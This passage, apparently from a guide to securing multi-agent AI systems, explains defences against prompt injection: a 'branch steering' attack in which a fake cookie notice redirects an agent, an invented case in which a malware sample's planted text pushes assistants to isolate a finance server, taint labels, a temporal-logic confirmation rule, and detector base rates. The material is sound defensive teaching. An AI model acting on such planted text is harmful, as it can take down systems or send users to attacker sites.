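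Restricting the answer to a single bit prevents it from carrying an instruction, but that doesn't help here because the bit can still give a false verdict, which may be all the attacker wants. A policy that accepted only trusted data would rule out any verdict, since the evidence comes from the attacker's file.

Foerster and colleagues showed how a false reading can misdirect an agent even when its plan is fixed. They call this attack "branch steering". They hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent's plan was to close any cookie notice, and the model that read the screen returned the location of the fake one. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site while still following its plan.

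A designer can still limit the effect of a false verdict. The system can automatically block a file on a verdict of "malicious", because attackers rarely gain from having their own files blocked, but it should never release a file on a verdict of "nothing found" alone.

### An illustration: a malware assistant and a ticket assistant

In an invented example, a company's malware assistant examines suspicious files, and a ticket assistant uses the results to open and update tickets for the security team. The malware assistant reads samples without running them, on a worker with no keys and no network connection. The ticket assistant can also, with permission, disconnect a computer from the network.

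The designers keep a register of the channels that carry hostile material. Each entry lists an owner, an expiry date, where the material may go, and what should raise an alarm.

| Channel | Who controls the words | Permitted output | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload folder | The malware's author | Files to the malware assistant only | Another component opens a file |
| Decompiler output | The malware's author, in part | Code and strings to the malware assistant only | The worker tries to open a network connection |
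| Verdict | Possibly the malware's author | "Malicious", "nothing found" or "not completed", to the ticket assistant | Any other value |
| Written summary | Possibly the malware's author | Plain text on an analyst's screen; the ticket assistant gets only a variable name | Text from the summary in the ticket assistant's input |
| Ticket comments | Staff and customers | Nothing to the malware assistant | A comment in the malware assistant's input |

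Suppose a sample contains a string claiming that the finance server, FIN-02, is infected and that someone must isolate it at once. The label on the sample then travels as follows:

1. The file arrives in the upload folder. The harness labels it untrusted because of the folder, without examining the contents.
2. The decompiler extracts the string, which inherits the label.
3. The malware assistant believes the string. It returns the verdict "malicious" and a summary recommending that the team isolate FIN-02. Both inherit the untrusted label, but the verdict's label also records that it can have only three values.
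4. A policy accepts the verdict because of that limit, and the ticket assistant opens an urgent ticket. It places the summary in the ticket by its variable name, without reading it.
5. An analyst asks the ticket assistant to isolate the computer named in the summary. A quarantined model extracts "FIN-02", which is still untrusted, so the policy refuses until someone confirms the name from another source.

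Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule like the last one in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen before or after something else:

AG(host_from_qllm ⇒ A[¬call_isolate_host U call_confirm_host])

AG means "at every step of every possible path", and U means "until". Once the quarantined model has supplied a computer's name, the plan can't isolate a computer until it has run the confirmation step. Before the ticket assistant does anything, their software can reject a plan that lacks this step.

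The attacker has still put a false sentence on an analyst's screen. If the analyst confirms the name because the summary sounds convincing, the finance server goes offline. The confirmation screen should show that the name came from the sample and prompt the analyst for evidence from the server itself.

The label can also get lost. If the analyst pastes the summary into a ticket comment, the ticket system may store it as the analyst's own words, in which case the ticket assistant will later read the attacker's text with a trusted label. To detect this, the harness can add a random marker to each summary after the malware assistant writes it, much as Wang did to trace injected text between agents. If the marker appears in the ticket assistant's input, someone has copied the text across the boundary. The marker doesn't detect paraphrasing, so the ticket assistant should also treat comments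 as untrusted when it decides on consequential actions.

The malware assistant has only property A of Meta's rule, and the ticket assistant has B and C, so each passes when checked separately. Once the ticket assistant reads the summary, it has all three. Designers therefore have to apply the rule to the path the text takes as well as to each agent.

### What an injection detector adds

The company might also buy a detector that looks for prompt injections. Suppose it catches 99 percent of inputs that contain one and wrongly flags 1 percent of those that don't. The value of an alert depends heavily on how common injections are. If s is the share of injections the detector catches, a is its false alarm rate and p is the share of inputs that contain an injection, the chance that an alert is real is:

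P(injection | alert) = s·p / (s·p + a·(1 − p))

The table compares a malware laboratory where half the inputs contain an injection with an office assistant where one in 100,000 does.

| For every 100,000 inputs | Malware laboratory | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with an injection | 50,000 | 1 |
| Real alerts | 49,500 | About 1 |
| False alerts | 500 | About 1,000 |
| Missed injections | 500 | About 0.01 |
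| Chance that an alert is real | 99% | About 0.1% |

In the laboratory, an alert is almost certainly right, but the security team learns from it only that a malware sample contained hostile text, which the register already lists as expected. Nobody can usefully investigate 50,000 such alerts. The team can't assume that files without an alert are safe either, since 1 percent of the files that pass still contain an injection. Willison calls 99 percent "a failing grade" in application security because attackers look for the 1 percent that gets through.

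A real alert would matter to the office, but staff would have to go through about 1,000 false ones to find it. These figures also leave out attackers who tune their text to get past the detector, as Crawford and McClure did.

The laboratory can still use the detector's output as one sign of malware among several when deciding which files to examine first. But like any filter that processes only the text, the detector can't determine whether exposure was intended.

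Alarms should therefore depend on labels and effects. A label alarm goes off when untrusted text reaches a component that isn't supposed to receive it, regardless of the text's content. An effect alarm goes off when a component does something its job never requires, such as a worker that only reads files trying to open a network connection. Both can go off by mistake, usually because of a software fault or a missing entry in the register, but the team needs to fix those problems anyway.
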